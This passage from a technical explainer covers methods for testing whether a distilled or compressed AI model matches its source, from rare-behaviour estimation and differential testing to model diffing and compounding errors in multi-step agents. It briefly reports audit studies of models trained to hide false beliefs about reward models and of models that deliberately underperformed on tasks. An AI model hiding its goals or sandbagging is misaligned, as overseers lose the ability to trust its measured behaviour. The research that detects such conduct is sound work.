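The formula above also penalizes low estimates more than high ones. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Parulekar and Liu compared the earlier method based on internal activations, which tends to overestimate, with their own new method, which resembles subset simulation. Their method did better on scores that penalize errors in both directions about equally, except for a near tie on one model, while the earlier method did better on scores that penalize low estimates more.

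Finally, the "true" rates are also estimates. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%. A tester can't use such a rate to show that an estimator is accurate to within 10%.

Comparing a copy with its source requires an accurate ratio of their rates, which none of these scores quite measures. An estimator that always gives three times the true rate would do badly on a symmetric score but would get the ratio exactly right. An estimator that gives zero for one system and not for the other would be useless. The company can check an estimator by applying it twice to the source, with different random numbers, and seeing whether the ratio of the two estimates is near 1. It should also try the estimator on two systems whose rates differ by a known amount, using a behavior common enough to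 count directly.

### From one system to a pair

Each of these methods estimates the rate for one system. To compare two systems, a tester needs to use the same input distribution for both. Otherwise, a difference between winter and summer conversations could look like a difference between the systems.

The search for triggers has to cover both systems too. If the tester oversamples only the inputs that trigger the source, any new triggers in the copy will rarely appear, and the copy's estimated rate will be too low. A better method is to build one distribution, q_S, around the source's triggers and another, q_C, around the copy's, then draw half the inputs from each. Both systems run on all the inputs, and each input has the weight

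p(x) / (½ q_S(x) + ½ q_C(x))

As in Kim and colleagues' method, it is sensible to mix in some ordinary inputs as well.

Each rate needs a measure of uncertainty. For subset simulation, the simplest way to get one is to repeat the whole procedure. Suppose the company runs it five times on each system, and the logarithms of the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5) = 0.19, which is small enough to test whether the two rates agree within a factor of two. Repetition doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run, such as the search always missing one type of trigger.

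Even a precise match in rates can hide moved triggers. Suppose source and copy both run on the same 400,000 conversations.

| | Copy refers | Copy doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source refers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Source doesn't | 30 | 399,930 | 399,960 |
| Total | 40 | 399,960 | 400,000 |

Both systems refer 1 customer in 10,000. The ratio of their referral rates is 1, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 1.38, so the copy easily passes a test that allows a factor-of-two difference. But it misses 30 of the 40 emergencies that the source referred, which is far outside the company's limit.

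The tester should therefore run each system's triggers on the other system and report the trigger overlap in both directions. Here, 25% of each system's triggers also work on the other. The two figures can differ. If the copy responded to all the source's triggers and an equal number of others, 100% of the source's triggers would work on the copy, but only 50% of the copy's triggers would work on the source.

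The overlap is more informative with two adjustments. If the inputs came from oversampling, each should count according to its weight. Otherwise a hundred variations on one unusual phrase could dominate the result, even if customers almost never use it. If the systems choose their words at random, the source may not respond to all of its own triggers a second time. If it responds to 36 of the 40 when the company runs them again, the retest ceiling is 90%, and the copy's 25% should be compared with that.

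### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

When a test produces hundreds of thousands of replies, another language model usually grades whether each one shows the behavior. A grader that wrongly flags 1 reply in 1,000 would be excellent for most purposes, but if the behavior occurs in 1 reply in 10,000, that grader produces about ten false alarms for every real case.

In 360,000 conversations, such a grader would flag about 396 of the source's replies, of which 36 are real referrals. If the copy had lost the behavior completely, the grader would still flag about 360 of its replies. The ratio would be 0.91, with a 90% interval from 0.81 to 1.02, and the copy would pass the test.

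Subtracting the false alarms doesn't work well, because the result is very sensitive to the grader's error rate. If the company believed that rate was 1.05 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its estimate of the source's referral rate would fall by half. Having gas engineers read the flagged replies is more reliable, and they could check the roughly 756 from both systems in a few days.

Reading flagged replies doesn't reveal the events that the grader missed. Missed events distort the comparison if the grader misses a larger share of one system's events than of the other's, for example because the copy words its referrals differently. The company can test for this by having people write referrals in each system's style and counting how many the grader recognizes.

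Searching for triggers makes grading errors more damaging because the search moves toward whatever the grader scores highly, which can include nonsense that the grader misjudges. Angell and colleagues name grader error as a limitation of their method. They partly guarded against it in their tests of flattery and invented facts by also requiring each reply to be coherent.

### Artificial prompts and untested tails

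A method that must calculate p(x) needs an input distribution with a known formula, and nobody has a formula for what customers write. RareTrap's prompts come from a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say their results should not be read as rates in real use.

Such a distribution can still be used to compare two systems, because both receive the same prompts, but the comparison may not hold for other prompts. Eshra and colleagues measured how often two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, fell into repeating themselves. With prompts built from one small model's vocabulary, the rates were 5.7% and 5.0%, well within a factor of two. With prompts built from another model's vocabulary, they were 0.61% and 0.09%, which differ by a factor of about seven. If one of these models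 had been a copy of the other, it would have matched its source on the first set of prompts but not on the second.

OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current private traffic, or may produce them at different rates. The company could use artificial prompts to search for triggers, have gas engineers pick out those that resemble what a customer might write, and estimate the rates from its own recent conversations.

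Extrapolation has a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues predicted the results of tests at most about a thousand times larger than the ones they started from. A service that handles billions of messages would need forecasts that go much further, and the pattern might not hold that far. Extrapolation would also fail for a behavior that depends on something absent from the test. If the copy ignores emergencies only when customers describe them in Welsh, the largest probabilities in a set of English conversations would show no sign of it.

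The company can check how far its forecasts hold before using them. It could fit the line to 1,000 conversations, forecast the largest probability among the next 30,000, and then measure that probability for both systems. If the forecast is wrong at 30,000, the company has no reason to trust it at 7 million, about a year of its traffic.

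## Searching for differences nobody listed in advance

The boiler company's specification covers ordinary help and emergency referrals. A copy could pass tests of both and still invent discount codes, which nobody thought to test for. To find such faults, a tester has to run both systems on many inputs and look for any disagreement.

### Differential testing

Software engineers call this differential testing. They generate many inputs, run two programs that should behave alike, and keep the inputs that produce different outputs. They don't need to know the right output, because they can check each program against the other. The two programs are often an old and a new version of the same code. *DiffTestGen* (2026), for example, uses a language model to write tests aimed at the code that changed. *DiffGAN* (2024) recommends differential testing for compressed models too, but testers can't target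 changed lines there, because the weights differ throughout the model.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, searched for disagreements between image classifiers and their pruned, quantized or distilled copies. Their tool, DFLARE, works as follows:

1. Take an image that both models label the same way.
2. Alter it slightly.
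3. Run both models on the altered image. If the labels differ, save the image and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the alteration if it moved the two models' probabilities further apart or produced outputs unlike any seen so far. Return to step 2, favoring the kinds of alteration that have worked best.

Three of the copies disagreed with their sources on at most 0.62% of the standard test images. But across 21 pairs of source and copy, DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, after about 25 queries on average. An earlier tool needed about 3,600 queries and often failed on large photographs.

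A copy can agree with its source on nearly all ordinary images and still disagree on a slightly altered version of almost any of them. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence against a copy. Disagreements matter more if they occur on inputs users might plausibly send, or if many of them share a pattern.

### Inputs built to make two models disagree

A tester who can calculate gradients can use them to search directly for inputs on which two models disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) used this method to find out which of several neural networks best matched human vision, with people as the source and the networks as candidate copies. Accurate networks give the same answers on most ordinary images, so those images can't show which network is more like a person. A controversial stimulus is an input to which two models give clearly different answers.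 If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other classifies it as a 3, a person's answer can match at most one of them.

For networks A and B, the score of an image x is

min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

where p_A(7|x) is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7, the score is min{0.9, 0.95, 0.8, 0.9} = 0.8. The researchers started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the score. They accepted images that reached 0.75.

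"Controversial stimuli: Pitting neural networks against each other as models of human cognition" compared nine networks that recognize digits, using images designed to make two networks disagree. Thirty people judged 720 of these images. When both networks had learned only to tell digits apart, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. The network that best matched human judgments had also learned what each digit looks like, but it did not fully explain those judgments.

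For some pairs of networks and digits, the search never reached a score of 0.75. The two networks may treat those digits the same way, or small adjustments may have stopped raising the score too early, so a failed search doesn't prove that the networks agree.

A tester can also run the search directly on a source model and its copy. Gas engineers should then pick out the inputs a customer might write, as with other artificial prompts.

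### Confirming a finding on new inputs

A search that picks the most striking of many cases will pick some that arose by chance. In the earlier example, two runs of the company's source model differed on 200 of 4,000 conversations. Someone who searched those 200 for a pattern could easily find one, even though both sets of replies came from the same model.

The tester should write down each suspected pattern as a prediction, such as "the copy offers discounts more often when customers complain about price", and test it on conversations that the search did not use. Whoever grades the replies shouldn't know which system wrote them. A second run of the source on the same conversations shows how much difference to expect from chance alone.

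Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They sorted prompts by topic and collected replies from two models. For each topic, one language model read about 20 pairs of replies and proposed a difference. A second language model then scored how well new, unlabeled replies fitted the description of one model or the other. The researchers accepted a difference if the scores separated the two models, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. Each proposed difference cost about nine cents to generate and check.

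The researchers tested the method by giving a model one of 36 personas through an added instruction and comparing it with the same model without the instruction. The method identified the persona in all 144 runs, even though they left out prompts on the persona's topic. This was a fairly easy test, because such an instruction can affect almost every reply.

They also examined three models that other methods had altered. The table shows how many of the proposed differences passed the check, averaged over three runs.

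| Alteration | Prompts about values and personality (135 proposed) | Texts to complete about people and groups (50 proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a reasoning model | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The edited model brought up Albania and the Soviet Union in unrelated replies, apparently because one of the ten edits concerned Albania's capital. Its answers to yes-or-no questions from a standard benchmark barely changed. The model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter seemed unaffected on the first set of prompts, but on the second it left more blanks and made more factual errors.

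The distillation result compares the student with the model it was before distillation, so it doesn't show how well the student matches its teacher. Testing a copy would require running the same procedure on the source and the copy. Pope and colleagues also warn that the procedure may miss rare failures because it looks at typical replies. A description that passes the check can still be partly wrong, because one that combines several traits may separate the models even if only one of those traits differs between them.

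### Two ways of describing differences in replies

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models, using their replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group.

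The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, often corresponds to something recognizable, such as legal language or table formatting. The researchers had a separate model read all the replies and looked for features that were active more often on one system's replies than on the other's. Neither method needs access to the internals of the systems being compared.

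A language model then judged the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the model rated one reply as showing the behavior more strongly than the other. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the stronger reply came from the predicted system.

The researchers tried both methods on two models with planted differences. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, which both methods detected. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts, but an accuracy of 100%. The chance of getting all 17 right by guessing is 1 in 131,072. Only the method based on a language model detected that this model's replies were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

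The other model had learned to assume that its user was a woman, and both methods missed it. The assumption appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to reveal it, and it rarely showed even in the replies to those. The judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as evidence in one reply but not in another.

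The language model and the autoencoder both found an undocumented increase in tables between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But across all the differences found between these versions, average accuracy was only 63% with the language model and 72% with the autoencoder, where guessing would give 50%, so many of the differences were weak or doubtful.

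The number of new prompts limits how rare a confirmed difference can be. Suppose a tester checks 50 proposed differences and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting any false one. Each difference then needs a p-value below 0.001, which requires at least ten judgments, all correct. With 500 prompts, even a real difference can't be confirmed if it appears on fewer than 2% of them. The company's emergency referrals are 200 times rarer than this 2% threshold.

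### Comparing probabilities and internal features

Output probabilities can reveal differences that seldom appear in the text the models generate. *BehaviorBox*, by Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), looks for kinds of words that one model predicts better than another. It represents each word in a large collection of texts with 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the probability that each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of similar words on which the probabilities differ, and a language model labels the groups.

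On about 80 million words, two models from different families had nearly the same average score but differed on more kinds of words than any other pair in the study. The researchers checked eight predictions about which of two models would more often write a particular string, such as a comma or a tab. Six held in 500 new texts from each model, and three of these would still be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing eight strings. The autoencoder's groups came from the texts it was trained on, so this small check is the main evidence that they hold in new text.

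*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It subtracts one model's logits from the other's at each position in a set of ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. The two models must share a vocabulary, as a quantized model and its source would.

They tested this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One was that recipes should contain chocolate. Tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs appeared near the top of the list, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish texts also revealed a belief about color words that applied only in Spanish. This result somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because they knew the 52 beliefs when they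 matched the tokens. An auditor who saw only "population" or "math" on the list would have trouble guessing what had changed.

With access to both models' internals, a tester can train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for the activations of both models, even if their designs differ. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation where 102 of 2,048 known concepts belonged to only one model, this version found more of those 102 than ordinary crosscoders did, but it generally also produced more false positives.

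They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model. The features exclusive to Qwen included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and those exclusive to Llama included one for American exceptionalism. To check whether these features affect behavior, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model answered 30 prompts. The replies changed as expected, while the same change in the other model had almost no effect. In another pair of models, they found a feature they had not known about, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

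Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied across five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and narrower features about topics such as Taiwan in only two or three.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these methods can produce false positives because further training can change how a model represents a feature internally, and the methods can't distinguish such a change from a new feature. A missing feature likewise doesn't prove that the copy has lost the behavior. To support a claim about behavior, the tester should use features found in only one model to choose what to test, then compare the two models' replies.

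### When a search can be complete

A search can rule out every difference if the systems are simple enough. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. For example, a boiler's control panel might have four states and ten buttons. In 1978, Tsun Chow published the W-method, which tests whether two such machines behave identically. It works only if the machines have no randomness, the tester can reset them, and the number of states in the copy has a known upper limit.

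Let n be the number of states in the source (after merging any that behave alike), m the most that the copy could have, and k the number of possible inputs. Each test sequence has three parts:

- a beginning, chosen so that the tests together reach every state and use every transition of the source;
- a middle, which runs through every possible series of up to m − n inputs;
- an ending, from a set of sequences called W that tells any two of the source's states apart by their outputs.

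If the copy gives the right outputs on all of these sequences, it will do so on every possible sequence. The number of tests is at most

n² × k^(m − n + 1)

For the control panel, this is 160 tests if the copy has no extra states, 1,600 with one extra state and 16 million with five. The growth is unavoidable because five extra states can hide a fault that appears only after one particular series of six button presses. With ten buttons there are a million such series, and the tester has to try them all.

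A language model with a limited context and no randomness is a finite-state machine too, but it has far too many states for this method. Someone who builds a copy can also hide a difference that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

For small neural networks, testers can use a mathematical proof instead of queries. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes two properties that such a proof can establish for every input in a region. ε-equivalence means that the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε, and top-1 equivalence means that both networks choose the same label. Deciding whether either property holds is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every pair of networks.

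Tracking the difference between the networks directly can give a tighter bound than calculating each network's output range separately. Suppose one layer of the source multiplies its input by 2.0, the copy's layer multiplies it by 1.9, and the input lies between −1 and 1. The source's output then lies between −2 and 2 and the copy's between −1.9 and 1.9, and these separate ranges allow a difference of up to 3.9. But both layers receive the same input, so the difference is 0.1 times that input and can't exceed 0.1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that tracking the difference can prove two identical networks equal, whereas separate bounds can't rule out a difference.

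Teuber and colleagues' tool carries bounds on the difference between the two networks through every layer. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best competing tool. On digit classifiers, it proved 352 cases to the best competitor's 175, but these proofs cover only small changes to particular images. Top-1 equivalence usually can't be proved over a large region, because pruning changes some labels. So they also tried to prove that the copy gives the same label wherever the source is confident. For networks that classify particle collisions, they succeeded in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a general-purpose tool.

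*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in a different way, by certifying that the outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a stated share of a region of inputs. A full proof fails if the outputs differ by more than ε on even one input, so a copy that deviates on 0.5% of inputs fails just like one that deviates on 10%. Certifying a share is more practical, but the share is measured by the region's volume or under an assumed distribution, such as a uniform one. A tester can't learn from it how often users will send the remaining inputs, and a rare behavior could occur only on those inputs. The experiments used collision-avoidance networks and classifiers of digits and small photographs, all far smaller than a modern language model.

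### Reporting a search that found nothing

A finding of no differences means little unless the tester also describes the search. A useful report gives the amount of effort, including the number of queries to each system and the hours people spent reading replies. It also describes where the inputs came from, which languages and lengths they included, how the search altered them, and what settings the systems used.

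Testers should also report how well the same search finds planted differences. The boiler company could have one team make 80 altered versions of its source model, each with one new habit, such as inventing a discount code when a customer mentions moving house. Another team would then search for the habits without knowing what they are. The set should also include some unaltered versions, to count false alarms. Suppose the results are as follows.

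| How often the planted habit appears | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 conversations | 20 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 1 |

If the search then finds nothing in the actual copy, the company has good evidence against a new habit that appears in 1 conversation in 100, but almost none against one that appears in 1 in 100,000. For habits that appear in 1 conversation in 1,000, the search found 90%, with a 95% lower bound of about 72%. If the company had thought there was a 50% chance that the copy had such a habit, finding nothing would lower that to about 9% (0.05/0.55), assuming a 90% detection rate.

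These figures apply only to differences that resemble the planted ones, which are often too easy to find. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that models trained on one narrow topic are unrealistically easy to detect, so they also tested models whose training data contained up to twice as much unrelated text. They also describe a contest in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The company should therefore ask people who did not design the search to plant the differences, including some that depend on an unusual trigger or a particular language.

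## Testing copies that act over many steps

The boiler company's source model asks every customer whose boiler has gone out whether they can smell gas. Suppose the copy doesn't ask this. When a tester replays recorded conversations, the question and the customer's "yes" are already in the text, so the copy makes the referral every time. But in service, the copy misses the emergency when a customer smells gas and doesn't mention it.

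The replay is an open-loop test, in which the inputs come from a record and don't depend on what the copy does. In a closed-loop test, the copy's outputs determine the inputs it receives next. Any copy that drives a car, operates software or holds a conversation needs a closed-loop test, because one unusual action can lead it into situations the source never encountered. The copy has no training data for those situations, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

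### From errors per step to errors per run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Suppose the source always takes the same action in the same situation, and the copy chooses a different action in a share ε of the situations that the source meets. A run has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it isn't. The bound then follows in three steps:

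1. Until the copy first differs from the source, both meet the same situations.
2. The chance that the first difference comes at a particular step is therefore at most the copy's error rate at that step of the source's run. Over T steps, these chances add up to at most Tε.
3. After the first difference, the copy can lose at most 1 on each remaining step, or T in all.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most

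Tε × T = T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound on the copy's loss as the smaller of T and T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the run and ε is the copy's error rate per step. Doubling the length of the run quadruples T²ε, because the copy has twice as many chances to go wrong and each error can affect up to twice as many remaining steps. The bound is capped at T because a run can't lose more than all its steps.

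Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and its errors are independent. It errs at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs (1 − 0.999^1000). If it never recovers from an error, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, which adds up to an average of 368 steps off course per run. The table compares this with a copy that gets back on course after five steps.

| Steps in a run | Runs with at least one error | Steps off course without recovery | Steps off course with recovery |
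|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 9,001 | 50 |

In every row, the copy matches its source on 99.9% of steps in the recorded data. The recordings can't show which of the last two columns applies, because they rarely contain the situations that follow an error.

### DAgger and the copy's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a better bound for copies that have a low error rate in the situations they themselves meet. If ε is now that error rate, the extra cost is at most

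u × T × ε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the source takes over immediately afterwards. If the source can always get the car back on the road within five steps, u is about 5 and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If a single mistake can put the car in a ditch for good, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

Their training method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), aims at a low error rate in those situations:

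1. Train the copy on recordings of the source.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the source what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the copy on everything, and return to step 2.

The researchers used this method to train players for a racing game and for Super Mario Bros. It requires querying the source, so it doesn't work for someone who has only recordings. A tester who can query the source can use steps 2 and 3 without doing any training, because those steps measure the error rate that the linear bound requires.

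### Why the later results don't contradict each other

According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a copy trained only on recordings can avoid the growth in error as runs get longer. This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the second step of its derivation assumes the worst case, in which the errors fall in different runs. A copy with an error rate of 0.1% per step could instead go wrong on every step of one run in 1,000 and on no step of the others. It would then be off course for an average of one step per run instead of 368.

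Foster and colleagues showed that training with the log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the copy gives to the source's action, limits the share of runs containing any difference. The limit depends on the number of recorded runs but not on their length. This requires that the copy can represent the source exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total penalty for a run has a fixed cap. If every step can add to the penalty, the copy's shortfall grows in proportion to length. If the source also acts at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length.

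Distilled copies often fail the first condition, because a small model may be unable to represent a large one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that the mismatch between whole sequences can then grow in proportion to their length, even if the small model could have come much closer with other parameters. No training objective that adds up errors token by token avoids this in the worst case.

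When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a copy will almost never choose exactly the same action as its source. The two will differ from the first step onward in nearly every run, so counting the runs that differ is uninformative. A tester instead needs to know whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose the copy adds an error of 0.1 mm to the car's position at each step. If the car loses 1% of its accumulated deviation per step, it never strays more than 10 mm. If deviations grow by 1% per step, the first 0.1 mm alone becomes about 2 meters after 1,000 steps.

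Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even if the source acts smoothly and the system damps disturbances by itself. Recordings cover the source's usual path, but they may not reveal how the system responds away from it. Two systems can fit the same recordings but need different corrections, and a copy that imitates the source well enough on the recordings will destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a case, taking no action eventually worked better than any of the learned copies.

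This exponential growth is also a worst case, and it applies to copies that choose each action smoothly from the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes two remedies that can avoid the problem. One is action chunking, a common practice in robotics in which the copy commits to several actions at a time. The other is training on recordings that cover a wide range of states. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, so exponential growth is not inevitable.

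| What the result starts from | Growth of the extra cost with run length | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in the source's situations (Ross and Bagnell) | At most quadratic | None on recovery |
| Error rate in the copy's own situations (Ross and colleagues) | Linear | The source can recover quickly from one wrong action |
| Number of recorded runs (Foster and colleagues) | None, if a run's total cost has a cap | The copy can represent the source |
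| Error in continuous actions on recorded runs (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Exponential in the worst case | Simple copy, narrow range of recordings |

The results can all be true because they start from different quantities. A low error rate per step is compatible with every row, so a tester should also report the share of recorded runs in which the copy differs from the source at least once, which needs no new data. If the source acts at random, the tester should have it choose again in the same situations and compare the copy's share with the share of runs in which the source's new choices differ at least once from its recorded ones.

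### Text that the copy writes itself

A language model's output becomes part of its next input, so its errors can compound too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when the context already contains their own earlier ones, although letting them reason first reduces the effect. A copy's error rate is therefore probably higher in use than when measured on the source's clean text.

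On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text. The student writes a reply, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Developers of several leading open-weight models, including Qwen3 and Kimi K3, use this method. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the token-level version myopic because that version compares the two models separately at each position.

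A student and its teacher can agree closely on worthless text. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of replies containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% while students were being distilled on math problems. One reply repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. In another loop, the teacher and student had the same top choice at every position, and the median KL divergence was 0.0004 nats. Once a text has repeated a sentence many times, another repetition is the most likely continuation. When given the student's loops, the teacher continued 93% of them.

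Averaging over tokens makes this worse. Suppose a copy's normal reply has 500 tokens with a divergence of 0.05 nats each. In another reply, the copy writes 500 similar tokens and then gets stuck in a loop for 9,500 tokens, with a divergence of 0.0004 nats each. The loop raises the total divergence from 25 to 28.8 nats but lowers the average per token from 0.05 to 0.003, which makes the copy appear 17 times closer to its source.

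Long stretches of very low divergence are common. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found at least one in more than 60% of the student replies they sampled. Some are harmless because both models are following correct reasoning. But when the researchers cut off training replies at persistent stretches, the replies became 60% shorter and the students' average accuracy rose slightly, from 30.3% to 31.1%, so the students had learned little from the discarded text.

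Agreement on text the copy wrote is still somewhat informative. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens rose steadily in successful training runs and stayed flat in failing ones. A tester can report agreement, but should also report the total divergence per reply, reply length, and the shares of replies that loop, hit the length limit or reach the right answer.

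### Agents that take many turns

Asking the source what it would have done becomes less reliable as a run goes on. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher model into smaller agents for simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The more turns an agent had taken, the less probability the teacher assigned to what it wrote, and another 100 training steps barely helped. The researchers think the agents' errors had led to situations unfamiliar to the teacher as well. The low probability could also just mean that the agents' later turns were bad. But when the teacher took some of the turns early in training, the agents' success rate rose by about a quarter, which supports the researchers' explanation.

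*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also warns that a teacher's feedback can become less reliable as tool errors accumulate. Its example is an agent that calls a tool correctly and then ignores the useful result. A tester who compared only the tool calls would miss this failure, so the comparison has to cover whole turns and their consequences.

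### Driving on recordings and in simulation

Research on self-driving cars offers the most direct comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven systems. The open-loop score was the distance between the path a system planned and the path the human driver took. The closed-loop score came from letting the system drive in a simulator.

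The rank correlation between distance from the human paths and driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. The system closest to the human paths had the second-lowest driving score. With only seven systems, this correlation is not significant, but a moderate relationship is still possible. A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, lane departures and progress, matched simulator results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The system that came third on this score still came fifth in the simulator, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly.

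*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found very similar open-loop errors for three driving systems. When one of them drove by itself in a simulator, its error grew much larger as it predicted further ahead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. Open-loop scores often penalize a valid alternative to what the human did, and the other cars in a recording don't react to the system under test.

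Tests on recordings appear more reliable when the systems share a design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) compared models of one series that differed in training compute. As compute increased, failures in simulated driving fell in a regular way, as did errors on recordings. A tester who has compared the two scores for several copies of one design can therefore use recordings to screen the next copy. All these studies measured how well systems drive, not how closely one resembles another, but fidelity scores based on recordings, like driving scores based on them, leave out everything that follows from the system's own actions.

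### Handing over in mid-run

In a handover test, one system begins a run and another finishes it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used such runs to prove their linear bound, with the copy acting for the first t steps and the source for the rest. A handover test can show whether the copy has caused problems that the source can't repair.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine language models on two sets of conversations. One model wrote every turn but the last, and another wrote the last. They compared the second model's score with its score when it had written the whole conversation. The handover made a significant difference in 16 pairs on one set and 18 on the other, compared with about four expected by chance. On the second set, the effects ranged from −8 to +13 percentage points.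 The effects also depended on direction, so the effect of a handover from A to B is a poor guide to the effect of one from B to A.

Effects are larger on longer tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger coding agent at seven points in a task, using one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models, in a total of 58,000 runs. When the stronger agent took over with a full record of the weaker agent's work, it recovered only 47% of the quality gap for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair. When it received the edited files without the record, it recovered 64% and 84%, so much of the harm came from reading the record. When the weaker agent took over with the full record, the runs kept 50% and 79% of the stronger agent's advantage.

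None of these models was a copy of another, but the experiments show how sensitive the test is. A perfect copy could take over from its source, or hand over to it, without changing the results. Ganz and colleagues compared only tasks that had reached the switch under every version of the handover, because a run that finishes before the switch contains no handover.

### A closed-loop test of the support assistant

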